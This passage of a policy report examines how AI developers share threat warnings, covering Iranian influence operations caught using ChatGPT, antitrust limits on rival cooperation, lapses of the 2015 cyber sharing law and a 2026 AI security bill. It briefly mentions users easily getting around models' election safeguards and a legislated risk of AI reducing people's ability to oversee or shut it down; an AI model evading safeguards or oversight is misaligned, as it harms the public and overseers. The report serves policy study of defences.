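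In early August 2024, Microsoft published a report on websites it attributed to an Iranian operation called Storm-2035. OpenAI used the report to look for related activity on ChatGPT and found accounts writing articles for five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets. The same accounts also wrote short comments in English and Spanish. OpenAI traced the comments to a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram, which nobody had publicly connected to the websites before.

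OpenAI announced on 16 August that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) dates Microsoft's publication to "last week" and the bans to "this week", so the bans came less than two weeks after the publication. It is unclear how long Microsoft had known about the websites before publishing.

OpenAI then shared its findings with other companies, the US government and political campaigns. Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted before. Meta seems to have confirmed this quickly, since OpenAI's October report links to an Axios article of 16 August as the source. The OpenAI report dates Meta's earlier case to 2021 and links to a Meta report from December of that year. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the web version of the case, gives December 2022, which is probably a mistake.

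The X accounts were later suspended, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its information prompted this or what Meta did with the Instagram account. The clearest case of shared information leading to a removal is therefore the first one, in which OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts through Microsoft's report. Microsoft had named specific websites, so OpenAI could look for the people writing for them.

A drawback of publishing the warning was that the operators could read about it too. One of the ChatGPT users asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's. At least one operator had evidently read about the exposure and was still using ChatGPT.

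A private tip also proved useful in May 2024, when a source that OpenAI doesn't name warned the company that a suspected Chinese hacking group was sending malicious emails to its employees. OpenAI examined the servers and other infrastructure behind the emails, then found and disrupted a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure.

Storm-2035 continued after the bans. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five more accounts, banned by February 2025, whose output appeared on sites or accounts tied to Storm-2035 and another Iranian operation. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the operators had returned by June and were writing comments for X accounts that posed as residents of the countries they targeted. Sharing the details may still have made the operation harder to run.

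The A2Z operation, whose operator later used Anthropic's Claude, offers better evidence of disruption. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off the operation's access to ChatGPT, and the social media accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting and stayed inactive throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. But OpenAI may have missed other accounts, and most of A2Z's posts had attracted little attention anyway.

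### Why AI deception had limited effects in 2024

The Brennan Center acknowledged in 2025 that there was no direct evidence of AI-generated disinformation changing the result of a major election. Supporters of the companies' efforts can cite this as a success. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) credits AI developers and public policies with helping to protect the 2024 elections. That claim is broader than saying the accord worked, and it is easier to defend because companies removed operations and some may have improved their safeguards under public pressure.

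The accord probably explains little of the outcome. Most posts from the election-related operations that OpenAI found got few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed all of these operations in the second-lowest of six categories for reach. Storm-2035 had failed to find a real audience before OpenAI banned its accounts, so the bans can't have caused its failure. It also used ChatGPT to produce text, which the accord's definition excludes.

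Much of the cooperation would probably have happened without the Munich accord. Meta was already publishing reports on influence operations in 2021. Two days before the signing, Microsoft proposed common terms for the ways attackers use language models, and OpenAI later used those terms to describe what hackers had asked ChatGPT to do. The accord may have encouraged executives to give such work more money or attention, but the signatories' reports don't show that it did.

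*AI and Elections*, from the free-market think tank R Street, credits voters for staying sceptical of what they saw online. This fits the operations' poor reach, but scepticism is hard to separate from lack of exposure, because people who never see a fake have no chance to doubt it. But Adam Darrah, of the security firm ZeroFox, told News From The States that the public had unintentionally spread misinformation in 2024, often because of feelings stirred up by political division. If so, deceivers may not have needed AI, since an old photograph with a false caption can serve the same purpose. The accord acknowledged the danger of such "cheapfakes" but included no commitments about them.

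Some AI fakes may also have gone unnoticed, since companies can report only the operations they find. The low reach of the known cases is good evidence that those cases failed, but weaker evidence about AI deception as a whole.

### The 2026 midterms

The accord's commitments expired almost two years before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Munich Security Conference held a roundtable in February 2025 on the accord and the future of AI and elections, with 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and civil society, but no public successor to the accord seems to have been in force for the midterms.

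Government channels have also weakened. OpenAI passed its findings on Storm-2035 to the US government in 2024. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that the administration has since cut staff and dismantled centres that tracked foreign influence. In October, sources told DiMolfetta that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, 2026). Large companies with their own investigators can partly make up for this, but a small platform that relied on official warnings has fewer alternatives.

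Newton (2026) reported on election day, in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, that leading AI developers had set up their own election war rooms. A war room can speed up decisions inside a company, but competitors benefit only if the company contacts them or, as Microsoft did in 2024, publishes what it found.

Politicians complained that companies were doing less than before. In August, Representative Kevin Mullin led 18 lawmakers in challenging Meta over its rollback of election safeguards, according to his *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). In October, four senior Democrats urged technology executives to "enhance--not reduce" their election security work, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. One of them, Warner, said he had written to 25 companies about their promise to remove or clearly label AI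 fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he told reporters, as quoted in Belmore's *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (2026). Warner was giving his opinion while running for re-election, but independent tests also found weak safeguards. In September, Norden and Harris's *The Second AI Election* (2026) reported that users could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular AI models.

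Direct detection still produced results. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations the company had disrupted, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names, and Ahmed reports that they tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. A warning sent only to other AI developers and social networks would not have reached the editors deciding whether to publish the next story.

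## Staying within antitrust and liability law

Most of the exchanges covered here are between companies that may sell to the same customers, and contact between such companies can draw antitrust scrutiny. An exception is an AI developer warning a newspaper about invented journalists, because the two aren't competitors. A company that shares data can also face claims from the people the data is about. US law clearly protects sharing signs of a cyberattack, but that protection has lapsed twice and is due to end again on 11 December 2026. Companies that share warnings about AI models mostly depend on general antitrust rules and their lawyers' reading of them.

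### How contact between rivals can break US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually apply one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices or divide a market are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without asking whether they did harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

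Both standards apply only to agreements. If one developer postpones a model that failed a safety test and a rival then postpones its own, neither has broken section 1 as long as they decided separately. But companies seldom write down an illegal agreement, so courts also accept circumstantial evidence. Suppose three developers exchange launch plans on Monday and all postpone their launches on Friday. A court might infer, partly from the exchange, that they had agreed to postpone.

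Exchanging information can also be illegal in itself. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. The Supreme Court found a violation even though the companies had not agreed to charge the same prices, because a few sellers dominated the market and the exchange tended to keep prices level.

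In an older case, *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court instead allowed competitors to share information about customers. Builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a guaranteed price. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers and took all of it if the market price rose. The manufacturers compared their contracts to find the duplicates, which the Court accepted as a protection against fraud. They also exchanged the names of customers who were behind on their payments, without agreeing on how to treat them. AI developers could make a similar argument for comparing account details to find a customer who spreads distillation requests over several companies. Each developer would still have to decide for itself how to respond.

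The antitrust risk therefore depends on what the information reveals about prices, output or plans, and on how many companies receive it. An exchange among FS-ISAC's 5,000 financial firms is less worrying than the same exchange among the Frontier Model Forum's six members. A good motive may not help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

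### Six examples in order of risk

The table shows how these rules apply to six things AI developers might share or agree on. The order is approximate because a court would look at the details of each case.

| Item | Commercial use to a rival | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Malware hash | Almost none | Lawful, with express protection while the 2015 cyber sharing law is in force |
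| Jailbreak | Small, though it exposes a weakness in a product | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Customer ban list | Identifies customers | Defensible as a list of facts; dangerous as an agreement to refuse them |
| Unreleased model's test results | Shows how good the model is and that a launch may be near | Uncertain; depends on how much the results reveal |
| Release date | Lets a rival time its own launch | High risk, and possible evidence of collusion |
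| Agreed delay | Removes the pressure to launch first | Highest risk, possibly illegal per se |

Sharing a ban list is legally riskier than sharing a jailbreak because it could lead every recipient to refuse the same customer, who in distillation cases may also be a competitor. Companies are exchanging facts if one reports that an account used stolen payment cards and another checks its own records before closing anything, but they are organising a boycott if they agree not to serve anyone on the list.

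Members of Lantern and GIFCT already make these decisions separately, because each applies its own rules. This helps protect users from mistakes and makes it harder to argue that the members acted under a joint agreement.

A company that wants to warn others about an unreleased model can describe the dangerous behaviour and the test that exposed it, and leave out general performance scores and launch plans. It can also send the warning only to safety staff. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. Felstead suggests they may have feared attention from regulators, although a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well.

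A release date hardly ever helps another company find or stop abuse, so the sender would struggle to give a safety reason for sharing it, and the shared information is almost as useful without it.

An agreed delay can't be made safer in this way, because its purpose is to restrict work. Felstead describes a scheme in which developers would tell each other when a model failed a safety threshold, and all would pause work on similar models until they had reduced the risk. The scheme might be very useful, but a court could readily treat it as an agreement to limit output, a classic restraint that the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

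In a related promise, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AI with general human-level abilities first. A promise to stop competing could count as OpenAI's own decision, but assistance would presumably need the other company's consent, which is why Felstead thinks carrying out the promise might create an illegal agreement.

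### Guidance from the agencies since 2014

Companies were once just as nervous about sharing signs of cyberattacks. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that lawyers' warnings were making some companies hesitate. The agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust law did not and should not prevent genuine cybersecurity sharing, because technical threat data is very different from prices or business plans.

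Companies can learn from such a statement how the two agencies interpret the law, but private companies and states can still sue. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Just Security points out that enough doubt remained for Congress to pass the 2015 cyber sharing law 20 months later. That law may have only slightly changed what companies could lawfully do, but their lawyers could rely on it much more than on the agencies' statement.

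For other kinds of cooperation, lawyers could consult general guidelines the agencies issued in 2000. These explained how the agencies analysed collaborations between competitors and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. The underlying law didn't change, but cautious lawyers now had less guidance to cite when approving a collaboration.

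In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines. Several respondents, including the research organisation RAND, urged them to address AI security. The agencies had issued no guidance on the subject when the Just Security article appeared that summer, and antitrust experts were still asking for it that November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

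Companies can also ask the antitrust agencies about a specific plan. The Justice Department gives its view in a business review letter and the FTC in an advisory opinion. Both often take months, which is too slow for an engineer who has just found a working jailbreak. The delay matters less for a standing exchange, because the Frontier Model Forum could ask once whether its rules were acceptable and then share items under them every day.

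Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. It could help two developers planning a long testing project together. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause. Its notification process also suits formal contracts better than a quick call between researchers.

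### What the 2015 law protects

The 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats and defences with each other and with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the main protections. Companies that follow the law's rules are protected from antitrust liability and other lawsuits over the sharing. Nobody can obtain the shared information through federal or state disclosure laws. In return, companies have to remove personal information, such as the name of an employee who received a phishing email.

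The law doesn't permit competitors to organize boycotts or to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition. A bank can rely on it to send a rival the name of a malicious domain, but not to send a list of its customers.

It is less clear how far the law covers AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the text does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that he wanted Congress to add distillation attacks. Felstead also sees some merit in applying the law to AI research, but according to the Just Security article, the law leaves out the current risks.

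Whether a warning counts as cyber threat data probably depends on what it describes. If a criminal breaks into a developer's servers to steal a model, the technical traces are ordinary cyber threat data. A developer's discovery that its model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous biological virus is much harder to classify this way, because nobody has attacked a computer. A jailbreak falls between the two because it defeats a safeguard, but the person using it may have a valid account.

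In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the effect of this uncertainty. Experts told the GAO that doubts about liability were a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

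### Whether sharing fell when the law lapsed

The 2015 law's protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Companies could still share information during the gaps, and anything they had shared earlier stayed protected (Mayer Brown, 2025). The lapses are therefore a rough test of whether legal protection changes what companies do.

Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* cites a former Defense Department adviser's prediction that information sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". But Weiss (2025), in *A Looming Deadline*, promised that Health-ISAC, where he is chief security officer, would keep sharing information among its members whether or not Congress extended the law.

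During the first lapse, Michael Centrella of the security company SecurityScorecard wrote that indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, the most dramatic figure given. His CyberScoop opinion article, *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, cited "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners. He didn't name any of them, give the number of indicators before and after, or say which weeks he compared. No published data seems to support the figure.

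Even if the 70% figure is correct, it does not show that most companies stopped sharing, because a single platform supplied about 85% of the items in the government's Automated Indicator Sharing hub in 2024. If that platform alone had paused, the hub's volume would have fallen by well over 70%. Centrella also reported that several ISACs were sending alerts 24 to 48 hours late, and that healthcare networks had detected 12% more ransomware activity. Extra legal checks could plausibly have caused the delays. The rise in ransomware covers only a few weeks and could have many other causes.

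Later accounts describe a much smaller change. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) concluded that sharing "did not collapse" but that uncertainty slowed it. Weiss of Health-ISAC believed that companies had become less willing to share with the government and that federal agencies were sending less information back. Sabin's *BSA Warns Legal Hurdles Threaten Cyber Info Sharing* (2025) quotes Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complaining that the lapse had "reinserted lawyers into the conversation".

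Daniel, who had campaigned for renewal, warned in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025) that failure to renew would be a considerable blow to cybersecurity. In October 2026 he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. Companies had temporary protection for most of the year he was describing, so his remark doesn't measure the effect of the six-week gap. But because he supported the law, he had good reason to mention a collapse if he had seen one.

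The effect of the lapse is hard to separate from other events. A government shutdown began on 1 October, the day after the law expired, according to Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025). The funding bill that ended the shutdown also restored the law, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* adds that staff cuts were hampering CISA, the cybersecurity agency, at the time. MS-ISAC also lost the last of its federal funding on 30 September. If companies received fewer government warnings in October, that may be because the agencies had too few people at work to send them.

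The second lapse is even less informative. It began on a Saturday and ended the following Tuesday, so companies barely had time to change their procedures.

Companies may also have expected Congress to protect them retroactively. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. That is hard to reconcile with guidance from CISA, which Bureaucracy Times cites as showing that the protections were not in effect during both gaps. Either way, a company deciding whether to share in October 2025 couldn't be sure of later protection. But a company that thought renewal was likely would have had less reason to stop sharing than one facing a permanent end to the law.

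Losing legal protection seems to have slowed some sharing without stopping it. The effect on newcomers may be larger. Daniel thought the law's uncertain status had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. When the law lapsed, ISAC members could rely on ten years of contracts and habits. AI developers are still building their channels, so legal doubt could deter them more.

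### The deadline of 11 December 2026

Congress has renewed the law three times since its original expiry, each time for less than a year. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* gives 30 January and 30 September 2026 as the first two end dates. A stopgap funding bill in September moved the deadline to 11 December.

A longer renewal has support from both parties, the Trump administration and much of industry. The House included a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill it passed on 22 July, but the Senate's version has none. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension.

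The main obstacle to a long renewal of the 2015 law is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only if it comes with a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. This dispute has little to do with malware or phishing, and it concerns the agency CISA far more than the law, which has the same initials.

If the protections lapse again, companies can still share information, but new exchanges will not be covered. Companies could rely on contracts and point to the agencies' 2014 statement. That may be enough for a bank that has sent indicators to FS-ISAC for years, but it is less reassuring for a company deciding whether to send unfixed software flaws to Gold Eagle, the White House's new clearinghouse.

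### The AI security bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would create an antitrust exemption for AI modelled on the one in the 2015 law. The text of U.S. Congress' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

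- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company under their control, stealing, distilling or using AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI substantially helping someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, or causing its operators to lose control of it, with serious consequences
- AI substantially reducing people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down
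- AI improving itself or other AI in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weaknesses that let someone gain unauthorised access to AI, if the access creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could exchange information about these risks, or provide assistance such as software and staff, if they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of security. The purpose would still count as exclusive if an insubstantial part of the action had another purpose. A recipient would have to use what it received for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The Frontier Model Forum's list of nine permitted uses would be a good starting point for these controls.

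Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI solely to reduce a covered risk. Before starting, they would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing of the specific risk and the planned restriction. They would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure.

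The notice requirement applies only to agreed delays and limits, although the sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes it more broadly as notice before "any coordinated action". The bill's text would let a developer send a rival a jailbreak without telling the government. Requiring a legal notice for every warning would slow down warnings that need to be fast.

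A company that used the exemption in court would have to prove that it had more likely than not met the conditions on good faith and purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop good-faith cooperation by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a joint pause might delay fixing a known weakness in an old model.

Both the bill and the 2015 law list conduct that their data-sharing protections do not permit, including price-fixing and boycotts. But the bill's list omits customer lists and plans for future competition, which the 2015 law names. A developer might therefore be able to share a list of suspected distillers, or even a release date, if it could prove that its only purpose was security. The bill's list also applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to agreed delays. These two gaps are a good starting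 point for critics worried about misuse.

The bill deals only with antitrust, whereas the 2015 law also protects companies from other lawsuits. If a developer gave a rival the payment details behind a suspicious account, the customer could still sue for breach of contract or privacy. The bill also doesn't cover child abuse, terrorist videos or election deception, so Lantern and GIFCT would benefit little from it.

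Supporters of the exemption have tried to pass it as part of larger legislation. In June, Latta proposed similar wording in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the final version will include it. The separate House bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to U.S. Congress.

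### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that legal doubt stops useful contact long before any case reaches a judge. A researcher who finds a flaw has to persuade a company lawyer to study the facts, and may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The lawyer has little reason to take a risk, since the company may get no credit for a successful warning but could face years of litigation over a bad one. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason cooperation is limited. Small companies may find the legal work harder to afford.

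Meserole's testimony to Congress about distillation supports this, but Lehane's remark that OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety is evidence against it. Members also signed the Forum's sharing agreement without any new exemption. Antitrust law evidently doesn't prevent all sharing, but it may keep companies from sharing the most sensitive information. They can also use the law as an excuse to withhold information.

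The argument for allowing agreed limits is that some precautions are practical only if rivals take them too. When Anthropic first released a preview of its Mythos model, it gave access only to selected partners. Such a limit could make it harder for a foreign competitor to distil the model, but only if nobody else offers a comparable model to the public. Similarly, a company might be willing to give the government 90 days instead of 30 to test a new model, but not if its rivals could launch during the extra 60. An agreement would solve both problems, because no company would lose customers by being careful.

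The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists 14 supporting organisations, including Health-ISAC and several AI safety groups. Google is the only Frontier Model Forum member among them. The list is therefore not evidence of united support from the companies the bill is supposed to help, though the other members' absence doesn't mean they oppose it.

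### The case against

Critics suspect that large developers want protection from competition. If the leading companies agree to release models more slowly, each can spend less on competing and keep selling its current product for longer. They would also decide which risks justified a delay, and their safety standard might then require tests that a startup couldn't afford.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies' position from challengers.

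Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption. One pointed to a history of companies setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected that agencies and courts have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. If they accepted safety as a reason to restrict competition, other industries could ask them to accept jobs or environmental protection too. Several still wanted the agencies to issue guidance, which they can correct or withdraw more easily than Congress can amend a law.

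These objections are strongest against agreed slowdowns. The Chamber had asked its experts about companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and the administration criticised a request for a broad exemption with the same aim. Neither objection is good evidence of opposition to sharing jailbreaks or signs of distillation. In April 2026 the administration had promised to help companies coordinate better against distillation.

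The bill combines the two, which may make the data-sharing provision harder to pass. A narrow exemption for technical warnings would resemble the 2015 law and carry little risk of higher prices or fewer products. New agency guidance could provide some of the same reassurance sooner, especially if it included examples such as a jailbreak or a suspicious payment account. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, but plaintiffs would struggle to show that sharing a jailbreak harmed competition.

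Guidance can't do as much for a delay that companies agree on, because the agencies can't make a restriction lawful by approving of its purpose. If a delay is necessary, the government could order it under a law that applies to every developer, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement among themselves. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, arguing that developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first.

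### Competition law in the European Union

A US exemption would not protect a company from European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, and exchanging information can count as one. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that even a single meeting could be enough.

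The treaty allows restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share, restrict no more than necessary, and leave enough competition in the market. Companies generally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions. Sharing a malware hash should cause no difficulty because it reveals nothing about how a company plans to compete. Developers who agreed to a delay would find it hard to defend unless they could show that no milder measure would work.

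European law also encourages some sharing without exempting it from competition rules. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial firms may exchange indicators of compromise and other cyber threat information within trusted groups. Those groups need rules of conduct that respect the EU's competition guidelines, so a bank can learn about a malicious domain from a rival but can't ask about the rival's prices.

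## Getting members to contribute

A bank that can legally warn its rivals about a malicious domain may still choose not to. The warning takes its analysts' time and benefits other banks, and the bank will receive their warnings whether or not it sends any. Using what others share while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding, and it can leave an exchange with many members but few signals.

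### Ten companies with one signal each

Suppose ten companies belong to an exchange. Each can prepare one signal a month at a cost of $500, and each signal saves every other member $100. The sender gains nothing from its own signal because it has already dealt with the abuse it reports. Each signal therefore saves the other nine companies $900, a net gain of $400 for the group.

| What members do | Monthly result |
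|---|---|
| All ten share | +$400 each |
| Nine share, one withholds | +$900 for the one that withholds, +$300 for each of the others |
| One shares, nine withhold | −$500 for the one that shares, +$100 for each of the others |
| Nobody shares | $0 each |

A company is $500 better off if it withholds, whatever the others do. If all ten withhold, each loses the $400 a month it would have gained had they all shared. Sharing benefits the group whenever a signal saves each recipient more than about $56, but the sender would have no reason to pay for sharing it even if each recipient saved $1,000.

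Exchanging information repeatedly can give companies a reason to share. Suppose all the members stop sharing for good as soon as one withholds. A company that withholds saves $500 this month but loses $400 in every later month, so after two more months it has lost more than it saved. Sharing pays as long as the chance of the exchange continuing from one month to the next is at least five in nine. But the threat of ending the exchange works only if members can tell who is withholding, and a company that sends nothing may have found nothing.

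The exchange could instead shut out only the company that withholds signals. That company would get $400 if it shared and nothing if it didn't, so it does better to share even if the exchange closes next month. But a member could easily meet this requirement with a signal that costs $10 to prepare and helps nobody. The requirement could also drive out small companies. If one of them has to hire outside lawyers and each signal costs it $1,000, it will leave because it receives only $900 of help in return. Its users then lose that protection, and the other members gain nothing from its departure.

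### The costs of sending a signal

The most obvious burden on members is staff time. Lantern requires no engineers, according to the Tech Coalition, but members have to train staff, review signals, and assess how they protect shared data. Legal review also takes time.

A company that reports a break-in also exposes its own failure. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two examples of what can go wrong. In 2003 a security company called Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government, claiming that CERT had told third parties, including potential competitors, about flaws the company had reported. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

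Finally, sharing a useful signal may help a rival. If customers leave a company after a break-in, its competitors may gain some of them, so a competitor with a signal that could prevent the break-in has a reason not to share it.

### When sharing lowers a company's own spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that companies may free-ride even if sending a signal costs nothing and they gain no customers from their rivals' misfortunes. In their model, each of two companies chooses how much to spend on security, aiming to minimise that spending plus its expected loss from a break-in. When a company shares a proportion of what it learns, the same proportion of its spending also protects its partner.

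In the simplest version, each dollar of spending that the partner shares replaces a dollar of the company's own. A company that would spend *x\** alone spends *x\** − *θy*, where *y* is the partner's spending and *θ* is the fraction the partner shares. If each company would spend $100 alone and each shares half of its spending, each spends about $67 and gets another $33 of protection from its partner. Both are then as secure as they would be alone, at two-thirds of the cost.

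If the first company stops sharing and its partner continues, the partner has to spend the full $100 again. Half of that protects the first company, which can cut its own spending to $50, saving another $17. The partner has the same incentive, and Gordon and colleagues prove that if both can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

More generally, sharing lowers a company's spending whenever its partner's information makes the company's next dollar of security spending less useful. Security can still improve. In one of the paper's formulas, with a potential loss of $100, a company that receives $3 worth of shared spending cuts its own from $9 to $4, yet its chance of a break-in falls from 10% to 5%. In another example, spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still comes out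 ahead, because it saves 0.14 and adds less than 0.01 to its expected loss. That result is less reassuring for child safety, where most of the harm falls on children and doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

Gordon and colleagues suggest using charges to prevent free-riding. After a break-in, the victim's partner would pay an amount equal to the victim's loss. Each company would also receive a fixed payment equal to the loss its partner could expect if both shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A company that withheld information would then pay for the losses this caused its partner. But the exchange would have to know every member's losses and how well its defences work, which is information companies tend to keep private.

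### When rivals gain from sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two rivals decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Sharing can hurt the sender, because news of its weaknesses may leak and scare off customers. But it also makes customers more confident in the rival that receives the information. The rival can then charge more, which lets the sender raise its price too.

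Up to a point, the gain from sharing is larger than the cost of leaks, so both companies share some information but never all of it. When one company shares more or invests more in security, the other does too, as long as a company's security investment doesn't take too many customers from its rival. Larger companies share more because they have more sales to gain. Companies whose products are close substitutes also share more, since they benefit most from weaker price competition.

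These results depend on customers rewarding companies for sharing. If sharing made customers less willing to buy the rival's product, neither company would share anything. Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind security vendors such as Symantec, whose business customers may well care whether a vendor shares. Few families probably choose a game because its maker belongs to Lantern. Regulators would also be unlikely to welcome an exchange that companies joined because it let them raise prices.

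AI developers have a more direct commercial reason to share signs of distillation. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as protecting their commercial edge against Chinese rivals that undercut their prices. Helping a competitor is easier to justify when both are losing customers to the same third company. Developers have no such reason to share a jailbreak for biological weapons, although the harm could be much greater.

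### How many members contribute

Members do contribute to these exchanges, although the simplest models predict that they wouldn't. Contribution rates are hard to compare because the bodies that publish counts measure different things, and others publish none.

| Body | Members | Members that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern, 2024 | 26 | 8 shared signals (31%) |
| Lantern, 2025 | 31 | 15 shared signals (48%) |
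| RH-ISAC, 2025 | 333 core members | 59% shared intelligence |
| FS-ISAC, 2025 | More than 5,000 | Not published |
| GIFCT, 2025 | 39 | Not published |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2026 | 6 | Not published |

Lantern has the best figures. In 2025, 15 of the 28 members allowed to upload signals did so. The other three members were financial institutions, which aren't allowed to. The number of members reporting outcomes rose from 9 to 21. In the same report that gives these figures, the Tech Coalition says its enforcement totals draw on data from 26 companies. It doesn't explain why this is more than 21, but some companies may have answered its annual survey without having results to report.

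Eight companies were enrolled in Lantern but not contributing regularly: Adobe, Cloudflare, Depop, OnlyFans, Patreon, Quora, Yubo and Zoom. The Tech Coalition accepts that companies need time to set up their procedures. That may be why some of the eight weren't contributing regularly, but Quora has been a member since Lantern launched in 2023.

A company that uploads one signal counts as much as one that uploads 100,000. The Tech Coalition gives some figures by sector but none for individual companies. In 2025, social media companies supplied 1,208 of the 1,215 signals about sextortion, the use of sexual images for blackmail. File-sharing services supplied 77% of the signals about people distributing abuse material. Part of this imbalance is due to differences in what each kind of service can see, rather than free-riding.

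Free-riding may also affect what members send. The number of web addresses shared through Lantern quadrupled in 2025, while the number of account details, which need more legal care, fell sharply. This is consistent with companies contributing mostly what is easy to prepare. A rule that only counted uploads would encourage members to send more of this easy material.

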